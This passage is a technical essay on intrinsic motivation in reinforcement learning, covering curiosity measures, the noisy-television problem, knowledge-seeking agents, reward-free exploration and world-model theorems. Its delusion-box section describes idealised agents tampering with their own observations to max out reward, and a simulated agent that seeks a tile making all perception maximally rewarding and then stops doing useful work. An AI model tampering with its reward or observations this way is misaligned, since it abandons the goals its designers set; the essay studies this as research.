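Lewandowski and colleagues don't say whether their policies had biases, but biases wouldn't help. The bias would have to be positive to get the signs right at both steps 1 and 4, and negative to get them right at both steps 2 and 3. A policy with spare outputs that it could read back, like those in the experiment, could avoid the problem by keeping track of the step and ignoring the inputs. Presenting the inputs in random order would prevent this. The interactivity would still be near zero, because the past wouldn't help predict the inputs, and the inputs determine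 the answers.

A ReLU network, by contrast, can solve the task with four units and no biases. The product of the inputs equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|x_1+x_2|-|x_1-x_2|\right)$$

and two ReLU units can compute each absolute value. The ReLU policies were the ones that collapsed in the interactivity experiment. On this task, then, the kind of network with the worse score has the capacity, and the kind with the better score lacks it.

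Researchers who study how recurrent networks process signals already measure capacity separately for each function, using a method called information processing capacity. *Memory–Non-Linearity Trade-Off in Distance-Based Delay Networks* describes the method. They feed a network random inputs, train a readout to reproduce some function of recent inputs from the network's activity, and take the squared correlation between the readout and the correct values. *Leveraging heterogeneity for neural computation with fading memory* distinguishes capacity for linear functions, which involve no products of inputs, from capacity for nonlinear ones. The product of two independent ±1 inputs has zero correlation with any weighted sum of them, so a purely linear network has zero capacity for this function however wide it is. A system may also have to give up one kind of capacity to gain another. *A refined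 information processing capacity metric allows an in-depth analysis* (Schulte to Brinke, Dick and colleagues, 2023) examines this trade-off between memory and nonlinearity.

### Finding the behaviour

An agent that could produce a behaviour may still have no practical way to learn it. For example, an agent with 1,000 bits of capacity can easily store a 20-bit access code. But if only the correct code earns a reward and wrong codes give no hint, the agent will need about half a million attempts on average to find it among the 1,048,576 possibilities. It also has to reach the keypad, which depends on how widely it explores.

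The agents in the interactivity experiment had a much easier search than an agent in an unfamiliar building would have. Their world consisted only of their own actions, so they could calculate exactly how a small change in policy would change the score. The agent in the building would have to estimate this from experience. Even with a perfect model, the agents with ReLU policies failed to find behaviour that those policies could represent, which is direct evidence that an agent cannot always learn the behaviour it can represent.

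### The nearest experimental evidence

Lewandowski and colleagues' experiment included no external reward, so it doesn't test the speculation. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of it. The closest evidence comes from experiments on *predictive information*, which Lewandowski and colleagues list as related to interactivity.

Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, studied the simplest form of predictive information, the mutual information between an agent's sensor readings at one step and those at the next. Like interactivity, this quantity is high when behaviour is varied overall but predictable from what came before. They expected an agent that maximised it to discover regularities useful for any task. They added it, with a small weight, to the external reward in three simulated tasks.

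One task was to swing up a pole hinged to a cart and keep it upright. A balanced pole keeps the sensor readings nearly constant, so the goal conflicts with the intrinsic reward. The intrinsic reward sped up learning early on, but the advantage had mostly disappeared after about 5,000 of the 10,000 training rounds, and Zahedi and colleagues did not consider the results significant. The intrinsic reward had no noticeable effect on a six-legged robot learning to walk on flat ground. It helped most when a six-legged robot had to escape from a walled trap and earned no external reward until it was out. With the highest walls, robots with the intrinsic reward learned to escape in about 1,000 rounds, compared with about 5,000 for robots without it. But by the end of training they did no better than the others, and in some settings they did worse.

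Zahedi and colleagues also tried rewarding only the entropy of the sensor readings, without requiring the readings to be predictable. This worked at least as well as predictive information in every task. The early gains therefore probably came from making the agents try varied movements. Predictive information, like interactivity, combines complexity with predictability, but that combination seems to have added nothing here.

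These results are evidence about whether such a reward helps training, but not about whether an agent's score indicates its capacity, because Zahedi and colleagues didn't compare the scores of different learning algorithms with the tasks that each could learn. The measure also extends only one step ahead, whereas interactivity can cover a long history. So the experiments make the speculation a little less attractive but don't refute it.

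### Replies on behalf of the speculation

Lewandowski and colleagues could fairly object that the product task holds the weights fixed, since they restate their speculation as a claim about learning algorithms, which change the weights as they go. In the four-step cycle, the second input alternates between 1 and −1. No fixed linear map can get every step right, but a policy that outputs $w x_1$ can if its learning rule switches the weight $w$ between 1 and −1 at each step.

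But a learning rule can make these changes in advance only if it can anticipate them. If the inputs come in random order and a linear policy has to fix its weights before seeing them, it can be right for at most three of the four possible pairs. Lewandowski and colleagues' algorithm takes a training step after the policy observes its input and before it acts, so the update could in principle do the multiplication. Whether training on an external reward would ever produce such an update is an open question.

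The appeal to learning algorithms also means that a high score would mainly show that an algorithm hasn't lost its plasticity. Plasticity matters because an algorithm that has stopped learning can't acquire a goal that somebody sets late in its life, however much memory it has. But plasticity is only one of the things the agent needs. Lewandowski and colleagues may have meant only a necessary condition when they referred, in their second sentence, to "a capacity needed to learn other goal-directed behaviours". Even then, a low score would be ambiguous, because unstable training could also cause it.

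A still weaker claim is that learning algorithms that sustain more interactivity tend to do better at external goals. Isolated counterexamples such as the product task don't refute this, and there is some support for it from evolved agents. *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* mentions earlier work by Nihat Ay and coworkers in which predictive information reflected how well a simulated robot did in a simple maze.

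In *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013) simulated 126 evolutionary histories of 60,000 generations each, in which simple creatures with brains of 12 binary units evolved to cross mazes quickly. For each level of fitness, they found a minimum amount of predictive information between one state of the brain and the next, and this minimum rose with fitness. They found no corresponding maximum, other than the 12 bits that the units allow. A creature could become more complex without becoming any fitter, so complexity was necessary for success in these mazes but not sufficient. The speculation requires inferring ability from complexity, which these results don't support. The creatures also didn't learn during their lives, and the study measured only their actual behaviour, not what they might have learned to do.

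Joshi and colleagues' control experiment suggests that causation may also run the other way, with pressure from an external task keeping the simulated creatures' brains complex. After 45,000 generations, the researchers stopped selecting the creatures for speed and let random mutations accumulate. Within 1,000 generations, the creatures could no longer cross the mazes. Their *integrated information*, a measure of how far a network works as a whole instead of as separate parts, also fell almost to zero.

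### An experiment that would test it

A proper test would need a wide range of learning algorithms, and external tasks whose demands the experimenters know in advance. The algorithms should include linear, ReLU and recurrent networks of several sizes, each trained with several methods. Experimenters would have to control for size, because a larger network may well score higher on both interactivity and external tasks without either explaining the other. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) would be a useful model because it describes an embedded agent with separate limits on sensing, action and computation, which experimenters could vary one at a time.

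Each algorithm would first run for a long time on interactivity alone. The experimenters would have to score all of them with the same predictor and the same bound on actions, since scores based on each agent's own predictor aren't comparable. They would then give the external tasks to fresh copies of each algorithm. Suitable tasks include entering codes of 10, 100 and 1,000 bits, the product task in fixed and random order, balancing a pole, and playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who looks for patterns.

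On each task, the experimenters would first show the algorithm the correct action at every step. This removes the need to explore, so it comes as close as training can to measuring capacity. They would then repeat the task with only a reward, to measure adaptation. Another group of copies would maximise interactivity before starting the tasks, to show whether this practice helps or does harm. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a similarly ordered experiment, in which an agent with a world model develops exploratory motor skills before it pursues goals.

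If an algorithm repeatedly failed to learn a task with lower interactivity than it had sustained, even with demonstrations, that would be strong evidence against the original speculation. It wouldn't be conclusive, because better training might have succeeded, so the best tasks are those where one can prove that the agent lacks the memory or the right kind of function. The correlational version would still hold if, among algorithms of similar size and compute use, those with higher interactivity did better on the external tasks. But to be useful, interactivity would have to predict performance on those tasks better than a test that needs less compute, such as how well each algorithm keeps learning a long series of ordinary tasks.

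## Curiosity and what knowledge of the environment makes possible

An agent can sustain interactivity by learning to predict its own movements, without learning anything about its surroundings. Curiosity rewards an agent for learning about those surroundings. The argument that this leads to competence is that, to reach a goal, an agent has to know what its actions will do, and a curious agent can find that out before it has a goal. Belikov credits Schmidhuber with the first formal computational methods for artificial curiosity. Researchers have since used three main measures of curiosity, and the choice of measure strongly affects where an agent spends its time.

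### Prediction error, learning progress and information gain

*Prediction error* is the easiest of the three to compute. Before each observation, the agent's predictor assigns a probability to everything it might see next. The less probable the actual observation was, the larger the reward:

$$r^{\text{error}}_t = -\log_2 p_t(o_{t+1})$$

where $p_t$ is the predictor at step $t$ and $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation. An observation with a predicted probability of one in eight earns 3 bits, and one that the predictor was certain of earns nothing. Many systems have predictors that output a single guess instead of probabilities, and they use the squared distance between the guess and the observation.

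*Learning progress* is the fall in prediction error over time:

$$r^{\text{progress}}_t = \bar{e}_{t-k} - \bar{e}_t$$

where $\bar{e}_t$ is the average error around step $t$, and $k$ is how far back the comparison goes. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in this way in the early 1990s, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his coworkers later developed the idea for robots, measuring progress separately for different kinds of activity. The computable score for interactivity is a close relative, but it applies to the agent's own behaviour.

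*Information gain* requires an agent that keeps several hypotheses about its environment and gives each a probability. After each observation, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and its reward is the size of the change:

$$r^{\text{gain}}_t = \sum_{\nu} w_{t+1}(\nu)\,\log_2\frac{w_{t+1}(\nu)}{w_t(\nu)}$$

Here $w_t(\nu)$ is the probability of hypothesis $\nu$ before the observation and $w_{t+1}(\nu)$ is its probability afterwards. The sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the new beliefs and the old ones. Its expected value before the observation is the mutual information between the hypotheses and the next observation.

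### The noisy television

A television tuned to static is a well-known problem for curious agents because it is unpredictable but they can learn nothing from it. Suppose the delivery robot enters a room with a lamp switch and a television. It knows that the switch controls the lamp but not which position turns the lamp on, and it considers the two possible wirings equally likely. The television shows black or white frames at random, with equal probability. The robot initially considers two hypotheses about the frames equally likely, the true one and a false one that nine in ten are white. It then spends 1,000 steps at the switch and 1,000 at the television.

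The robot has a prediction error of 1 bit the first time it presses the switch. It has then learned the wiring, so it makes no more errors there. At the television, it initially gives white a probability of 0.7, so its average error on the first frame is about 1.13 bits. Once it has learned that the frames are evenly split, its error settles at 1 bit per frame and can't fall further.

| Total reward in bits | Switch, 1,000 steps | Television, 1,000 steps |
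|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1 | 1,001 |
| Learning progress | 1 | 0.13 |
| Information gain | 1 | 1 |

The 1,001 bits consist of 1,000 bits of noise and 1 bit of learning. Any sequence of 1,000 random frames has probability $2^{-1000}$ on the true hypothesis and negligible probability on the false one. The robot gave the true hypothesis a probability of one half, so its probability for the sequence was about $2^{-1001}$. Prediction error rewards all 1,001 bits, so it would keep the robot watching static forever. Information gain rewards only the bit the robot learned. Learning progress rewards the small drop in error per frame, from 1.13 bits to 1.

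Belikov describes another problem with predictors that make a single guess. A predictor that fits one bell curve to two separate outcomes centres the curve between them. At the television, it would always predict a grey frame and be wrong.

Learning progress and information gain avoid the trap only under certain conditions. A real robot estimates its average error from a limited number of frames, so the estimate can rise and fall by chance. If the designer rewards the falls and ignores the rises, the robot can keep earning reward from static indefinitely. Information gain depends on which hypotheses the robot considers. If they all say that the frames follow some fixed pattern, each random frame rules out about half of the remaining patterns, and the robot counts this as learning.

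### Curiosity without a score

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), by Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards, Deepak Pathak and colleagues, was the best-known early test of prediction error as the only reward. They trained agents in 54 environments, including Atari games and Super Mario Bros. During training, the agents saw neither the score nor any signal that a game had ended. The agents predicted a compressed version of the image, because predicting every pixel is difficult and mostly pointless. A random, fixed compression was good enough for many games, although learned ones seemed to carry over better to new Mario levels.

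In most of the Atari games, the curious agents scored higher than agents that pressed buttons at random. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and each missing brick creates an arrangement that the agent has seen less often. Losing sends the agent back to an opening screen that it can already predict. Burda and colleagues attributed the scores to game designers, who tend to give points for reaching something new because they want to keep players interested.

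If that explanation is right, the results are better evidence about games than about curiosity. Random play is a low standard, and the agents could not follow instructions. The random agent would have better served someone who wanted the wall in Breakout left intact. Burda and colleagues also found that a noisy television whose channel the agent could change slowed learning considerably in a simulated maze. More recent studies compare many curiosity methods on tasks that the researchers set after training.

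### Agents that seek only knowledge

Theorists have asked what an ideally curious agent would achieve with unlimited computation. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised reinforcement learner, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau replaced AIXI's reward with the aim of exploring its world completely, so the resulting agent needs no external rewards.

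Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare two versions. The *entropy-seeking* agent picks actions that make its future observations as uncertain as possible, given everything it believes. The *information-seeking* agent maximises expected information gain, which is equivalent to

$$V_I = H_\xi(e) - \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,H_\nu(e)$$

where $e$ stands for the future observations and $\xi$ is the agent's overall prediction, a weighted average over all its hypotheses. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. In other words, the information-seeker subtracts the noise.

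If every hypothesis is deterministic, there is no noise to subtract, so the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents behave identically. They respond differently to the television. Before the first frame, the robot's uncertainty is 0.88 bits, of which 0.73 is noise and 0.15 is information. Once the robot has learned that the frames are evenly split, its uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it noise. An entropy-seeker therefore values the television slightly more after learning all there is to know about it. Orseau acknowledged in MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that his original agent worked only in deterministic environments and might stare at a detuned screen forever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) showed that the information-seeking version does not mistake noise for information.

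Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built small approximations of these agents and ran them in simulated mazes. The entropy-seekers got stuck on noise and stopped exploring, while the information-seeker explored normally. But in another maze, where a dispenser handed out rewards, the entropy-seekers collected considerably more reward than an agent designed to seek it, and Aslanides had no good hypothesis for why. Part of the reason may be that the dispenser was itself a source of noise. In his standard maze it paid out at random, three times in four, which is 0.81 bits of noise per visit, so an entropy-seeker would have stayed beside it. If so, this is another case of curiosity scoring well because the designer happened to put the reward where the surprises were, although that doesn't explain why the reward-seeker did so badly.

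The most relevant theorem about these agents concerns *counterfactual* actions, which the agent could take but doesn't. Leike and Hutter explain that an ordinary Bayesian agent eventually learns how well its own policy will do, but generally doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. For example, a robot that always turns left may predict the left-hand corridor perfectly and remain wrong about the right-hand one forever. The information-seeking agent eventually learns to predict both. An agent would need this kind of knowledge if someone later gave it a goal down the right-hand corridor.

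Leike and Hutter also report that, in deterministic computable environments, both agents come to do as well as possible, as measured by entropy or information. A knowledge-seeker may be able to predict exactly what would happen if it carried a parcel to the study, and still have no reason to carry it there. Nor could anyone build the ideal agent. Approximately optimal versions are only *limit computable*, meaning a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but could not determine when it had settled.

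### From knowledge to competence

To deliver the parcel, the robot needs more than knowledge of its environment. It also needs a statement of the goal and a planner that can search its predictions for a way to reach it. Similarly, a chess novice who has memorised the rules can predict the result of every legal move and still lose every game. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) separates planning from learning because finding a good policy with limited computation is a separate problem, even when the true environment is known.

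To plan, an agent also needs to know what its actions would lead to. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" to mean very different things, including video generators, learned simulators and models that predict how a state changes. A generator that continues a film clip convincingly is of little use for planning unless it can also predict the result of a particular action. Even if a model is right 99% of the time at each step, a 100-step plan will work only about 37% of the time if one mistake ruins it. An agent that checks its progress and replans can do much better. For finite environments, researchers have proved how much exploration is enough to plan well for any later reward.

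Even perfect information-seeking can prepare an agent poorly for a particular goal, because a bit about one thing counts as much as a bit about another. If the house contained a book of a million random digits, the robot would learn from reading it, because the book, unlike the television, stays the same. Each digit provides 3.32 bits, so the whole book provides about 3.3 million. Finding out which of two doors leads to the study provides 1 bit. A robot that always took the most informative next step would therefore read the entire book before trying a door. This delay would matter a great deal to someone waiting for a parcel, but it doesn't affect the theorems about ideal agents, because over an infinite lifetime the robot would eventually try the doors.

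BayesExp, an agent devised by Tor Lattimore, is the clearest theoretical case of knowledge making an agent competent. As Leike and Hutter describe it, BayesExp explores to gain information for a stretch of time whenever the information it could still gain exceeds a threshold, and otherwise takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. The threshold falls towards zero, and exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time. If the agent's discounting meets a certain condition, its average shortfall from the best possible reward tends to zero in every computable environment, including random ones.

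So curiosity can provide the knowledge an agent needs, if the agent also has an ideal planner and a reward. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, and BayesExp might take longer than the age of the universe to perform well. The guarantee is also relative to the best the agent could do from wherever it has ended up, which is a serious limitation.

### The delusion box

Stating the goal is hard because an agent learns about the world only through its observations and may be able to tamper with them. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to change its own observations. They considered how four idealised agents would use it.

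A reinforcement learner would use the box to set its observed reward to the maximum and leave it there. It doesn't have to be sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau calculate that an agent expecting an average reward of 0.5 without the box will use it once it thinks the chance that the box is real exceeds two thirds, if not sooner. An agent with a fixed goal would do much the same, because Ring and Orseau define the goal in terms of observations, and the agent can program the box to display the shortest series of observations that counts as success. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would make the box show something as predictable as a dark room.

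The knowledge-seeking agent would avoid using the box constantly. Anything the box displays comes from a program the agent wrote, so once the agent knows about the box, it has little more to learn from it. The world behind the box is more complicated, and the agent would lose information by blocking it out. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeker might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

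They call their results "statements" backed by "arguments", not theorems, and the reasoning depends on an ideal predictor. An agent with limited computation might well be unable to predict a program it wrote itself. If it were rewarded for prediction error, it could have the box run a random-number generator and watch the output, which would recreate the noisy-television problem.

The recommendation also has a more basic problem. Knowledge-seeking agents resist the box because knowledge is their only objective. Once somebody gives such an agent a goal and it starts to act on it, it is a goal-seeking agent, and if the goal is defined by observations, it has an incentive to use the box. In one of Aslanides' simulations, a reward-seeking agent explored a maze in search of the dispenser until it came within planning range of a tile that would make everything it perceived maximally rewarding.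 It went straight to the tile and stopped doing anything useful. Curiosity would have helped such an agent find the tile.

### Exploration that ends in destruction

Many theorems about exploration assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their main theorem is about *strongly asymptotically optimal* agents, whose expected reward converges, in every computable environment, to the best available from their current position. An agent trapped at the bottom of a pit can meet this standard, because no agent could do better from there.

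The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Given this, Cohen and colleagues prove that every event either happens at some point or becomes inaccessible to the agent. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with more than a negligible probability. This applies to the agent's own destruction, so an agent that is never destroyed must at some point lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, since in the real world an agent could hardly lose that ability without losing many others.

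The proof shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it has jumped off the roof ten times without reward and decides never to jump again. There is a computable environment that is identical to the real one up to this point but in which the eleventh jump leads to maximal reward forever. The agent can't rule this environment out, and if it never jumps again, it will always fall short of the optimum there. An agent that is optimal in every computable environment must therefore keep jumping, and it must also keep trying any other computable course of action that it has endless opportunities to try. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 jumps is about 0.004%, and that chance tends to zero as the number of jumps grows.

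A slightly weaker version of the theorem applies to BayesExp, the agent with the clearest proof that knowledge becomes competence. BayesExp ends up destroyed or incapacitated wherever destruction remains possible, even if the environment contains a heaven. The same is true of all the other asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues knew of.

These results don't directly cover an agent that seeks only knowledge, because they define optimality by reward. Orseau and colleagues showed that their information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, presumably because an agent in a trap may have nothing left to learn. This may offer little protection against a trap that the agent has no reason to suspect.

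A reward-seeking agent can also protect itself by giving up some knowledge, as AIXI may. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one button always pays 0.5 and another pays either nothing or 1. The second button may start to pay at some unknown time, but it has an even chance of never doing so. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing it once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.59. If it still pays nothing at step 100, one more press would lower the value to at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying and never finds out if the button starts to pay at step 200. Cohen and colleagues propose a less drastic remedy, an agent that leaves its exploring to a trusted mentor and, in the long run, does at least as well as the mentor.

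### What a competent agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and picks its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its *depth* $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent's failure rate $\delta$ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. With $\delta = 0.1$, it must succeed at least 90% as often as that agent on every goal up to depth $n$.

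The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an experimenter wants to find out what a delivery robot knows about an unreliable lift. The robot must use the lift 100 times, but first it turns left or right. If it turns left, it succeeds if the lift works at most 40 times. If it turns right, it succeeds if the lift works more than 40 times. The robot's first turn reveals which outcome is more likely. If the experimenter repeats the test with 50, 60, 70 and so on in place of 40, and the robot switches from right to left at about 70, the experimenter can infer that the lift works about 70% of the time. The robot can't get these choices badly wrong without exceeding its permitted failure rate. By running similar tests for every state and action, the experimenter can reconstruct the whole environment.

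For a transition with true probability $P$, the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the agent is perfect at goals of depth 101 and the transition has a probability of 0.5, the error is at most about 0.07. The same limit holds at depth 1,001 for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, so even an agent that usually fails needs good knowledge of its environment to reach long goals. Rare events are an exception, because the first agent's error for a transition with a probability of 0.001 could be as large as 0.0045, and it might not know that the transition is possible. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no model of its environment, since it can know which action is best without knowing how likely any action is to work.

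Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that they can't fully observe. Agents therefore can't avoid the need for knowledge by acting at random, although for random agents the proof requires a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the agent doesn't have to master every goal of a given depth. A much smaller set is enough, in which each goal offers a choice between only two sequences, although the sequences can be as long as before.

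In these theorems, an agent "contains" a model if someone could work the model out from its policy. The agent doesn't have to consult a model when it acts, and the theorems don't specify how it acquired the information. They also don't show that knowledge produces competence. For example, a robot could store a perfect table of every transition in the house and still not move when asked to do something.

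However, the theorems imply that an intrinsic objective can make an agent good at a wide range of long tasks only if the agent also learns accurately what its actions do, whether or not the objective rewards that knowledge. An interactivity-maximiser that has only ever waved its arm in a dark room can't yet be competent in the rest of the house, whatever its capacity, because it has had no chance to learn how the rooms connect.

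## Exploration that prepares for any later reward

Theorists have worked out how much of a finite environment an agent must see to become competent in it. In *reward-free exploration*, an agent explores for a number of episodes without external reward. It then receives a reward function and must find a nearly optimal policy for it using only the data it has already collected. An agent that succeeds has zero-shot competence, although finding the policy may take a lot of computation.

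*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two practical examples of why this kind of exploration is desirable. An engineer may want one robot arm to do dozens of tasks without exploring again for each, and a regulator may choose safety criteria after the data has been collected.

### A combination lock

Suppose a door has a lock with 20 steps, and at each step a robot presses one of two buttons. A display shows the number of correct presses so far. A wrong press jams the lock until the next episode. A robot that presses buttons at random opens the door about once in $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ episodes.

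A systematic robot remembers which presses worked, repeats them in each episode, and then tries a new one. If the new press jams the lock, the robot uses the other button next time. It can make at most one mistake per step, so it opens the door by the 21st episode, and after 11 episodes on average.

This robot can open the door by preferring actions it hasn't tried, even if it doesn't know that anybody wants the door open. It does need the display, because without one the lock would be no easier than a 20-bit access code that gives no hints.

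### Exploring first and planning afterwards

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) proved that systematic exploration can prepare an agent for every possible reward in any finite environment with resets. The environment has $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's final policy may fall short of the best possible total reward by at most $\epsilon$ on average.

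In the exploration phase, the agent sets itself a target for every combination of state and time step, such as being in the kitchen at step 5. It receives no external reward, but gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, and uses an existing reinforcement learning algorithm to find policies that reach it as often as possible. It then changes these policies to act at random on arrival, so that it will try every action there. Once it has policies for all the targets, it repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, follows it for an episode and records what happens.

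In the planning phase, the agent can no longer act. It estimates a model of the environment by counting how often each action led from one state to another. When it receives a reward function, a standard planning algorithm uses the model to find a good policy for that reward.

Some states are hard to reach whatever the agent does, and it could never collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues' solution is to ignore any state that no policy reaches with a probability of at least $\epsilon/(2SH^2)$. With 100 states, 20 steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about one in 800,000. For all the other states, they prove that

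$$\max_{\pi,a}\frac{P^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \le 2SAH$$

where $P^{\pi}_h(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $\mu_h(s,a)$ is the corresponding probability in the collected data. Whichever policy turns out to be best, the data will therefore include a reasonable share of visits to the places where it goes.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, the same data are good enough for every reward function at once, including one that an adversary designs after seeing the data. But it relies on rewards having a limited range. Someone who cares a million times more about a one-in-a-million accident than about an ordinary delivery would have to set $\epsilon$ extremely low to get any useful assurance about the accident.

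### What it costs not to know the reward

Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithms and a term that matters less when $\epsilon$ is small. They also prove that any algorithm needs at least about $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case. An agent that knows its reward in advance needs only about $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$, so preparing for every reward multiplies the number of episodes needed by the number of states, $S$.

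To see where this factor comes from, suppose a faulty lift serves 100 floors and takes each ride to a random one, with a probability of about 1% for each floor. A robot takes 10,000 rides and counts how often it reaches each floor. Its estimate for any single floor will typically be wrong by about 0.1 percentage points, and its estimate for a set of 50 floors chosen in advance by about 0.5 points. But a reward might favour exactly those floors whose probabilities the robot has overestimated. These errors all have the same sign, so they add up to about 4 points. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of rides, so the robot would need about 64 times as many rides to reduce this total to 0.5 points.

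Jin and colleagues' proof uses a similar construction, with about $S$ such lifts at the ends of a branching corridor. Each lift has about $S$ destinations, so there are about $S^2$ probabilities for each action, and an agent that must be ready for any reward has to learn all of them well.

Later researchers reduced the dependence on $H$. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that Jin and colleagues' algorithm is wasteful because it learns to reach one state at a time. The algorithm in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) instead reduces the agent's uncertainty about the value of every policy under every reward at once. Pierre Ménard and coworkers then reduced the amount of exploration needed to about $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved that this is the best possible,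 up to logarithms, when an action's effects can change between time steps. The table gives the amount of exploration each algorithm needs in environments of this kind.

| What the agent knows while exploring | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the reward | $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ |
| That the reward is on a limited list | $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ |
| The reward itself | $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ |

A limited list removes the factor of $S$ because it's unlikely that any reward on the list lines up with the agent's errors. For the lift, a list of a few thousand sets of floors would be a tiny fraction of the $2^{100}$ possible sets. However, Ridel and Cohen's algorithm also needs about $S^2AH^4/\epsilon$ episodes for set-up, so the full reduction appears only when $\epsilon$ is below roughly $1/(SH)$.

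These rates describe how the number of episodes needed grows with the size of the problem, and they can be poor estimates for small problems. The 20-step lock has 22 states, one for each number of correct presses from 0 to 20 and one for a jam. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first row of the table gives about 770 million episodes, far more than random play needs. The rate has to cover environments with many chance events, whereas this lock is completely predictable. But with 40 steps, random play needs about 1.1 trillion episodes, and the rate gives only about 23 billion.

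### Visiting every state

Jin and colleagues' agent works through a list of targets, but a single objective can also make an agent spread out. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) proposed maximising the entropy of $d_\pi$, where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of its time that an agent with policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. This entropy is highest when the agent divides its time equally between all the states in the environment. Having many different states within easy reach at every step is not enough, because, as Belikov points out, an agent can have that and still never leave a small area.

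Hazan and colleagues' algorithm rewards an agent for visiting states it has rarely visited. Suppose a delivery robot spends 80% of its time in the hall, 15% in the kitchen and 5% in the study. The entropy of this distribution is 0.88 bits, well below the maximum of 1.58. Apart from a constant, the reward for each room is $-\log_2 d_\pi(s)$, where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time spent there. This gives 0.32 bits for the hall, 2.74 for the kitchen and 4.32 for the study. A planner finds the best policy for these rewards, which sends the robot to the study. The algorithm adds this policy, with a small weight, to a collection of policies, then recalculates the rewards and repeats.

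The robot picks one policy from the collection at the start of each episode and keeps to it, because switching between policies at every step can stop it from reaching places that a single policy would reach. For example, suppose a robot in the middle of a corridor has one policy of always going left and another of always going right. If it tosses a coin once to choose between them, it has an even chance of reaching the left-hand end, ten steps away. If it tosses a coin at every step, its chance of getting there in ten steps is only 1 in 1,024.

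High entropy doesn't always mean good coverage. If an agent visits 999 of 1,000 states equally often and never visits the last one, its entropy is only 0.0014 bits below the maximum. An algorithm that stops slightly short of the maximum could therefore miss a room altogether, and a later task might be to deliver a parcel there. Hazan and colleagues mention an alternative objective that prevents this, the average of $\log d_\pi(s)$ over all states, which falls to minus infinity if the agent never visits one of them. Jin and colleagues calculated that Hazan and colleagues' method would achieve good coverage with this objective, but the number of episodes in their estimate grows with $S^5$, though they don't claim that so many are necessary.

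Ridel and Cohen get good coverage much more cheaply with a related objective, the sum of the logarithms over all states, actions and time steps. Their agent approximately maximises it by earning

$$\lambda_h(s,a) = \frac{1}{c + N_h(s,a)}$$

for taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, where $N_h(s,a)$ is how often it has done so before and $c$ is a constant. This reward is self-referential, since it depends on what the agent has already done. So there is a proof that pursuing a self-referential objective can prepare an agent for any external goal in a finite environment, provided that the agent also has a planner. The proof depends on this particular reward and doesn't carry over to objectives such as interactivity, which an agent can satisfy without visiting new states.

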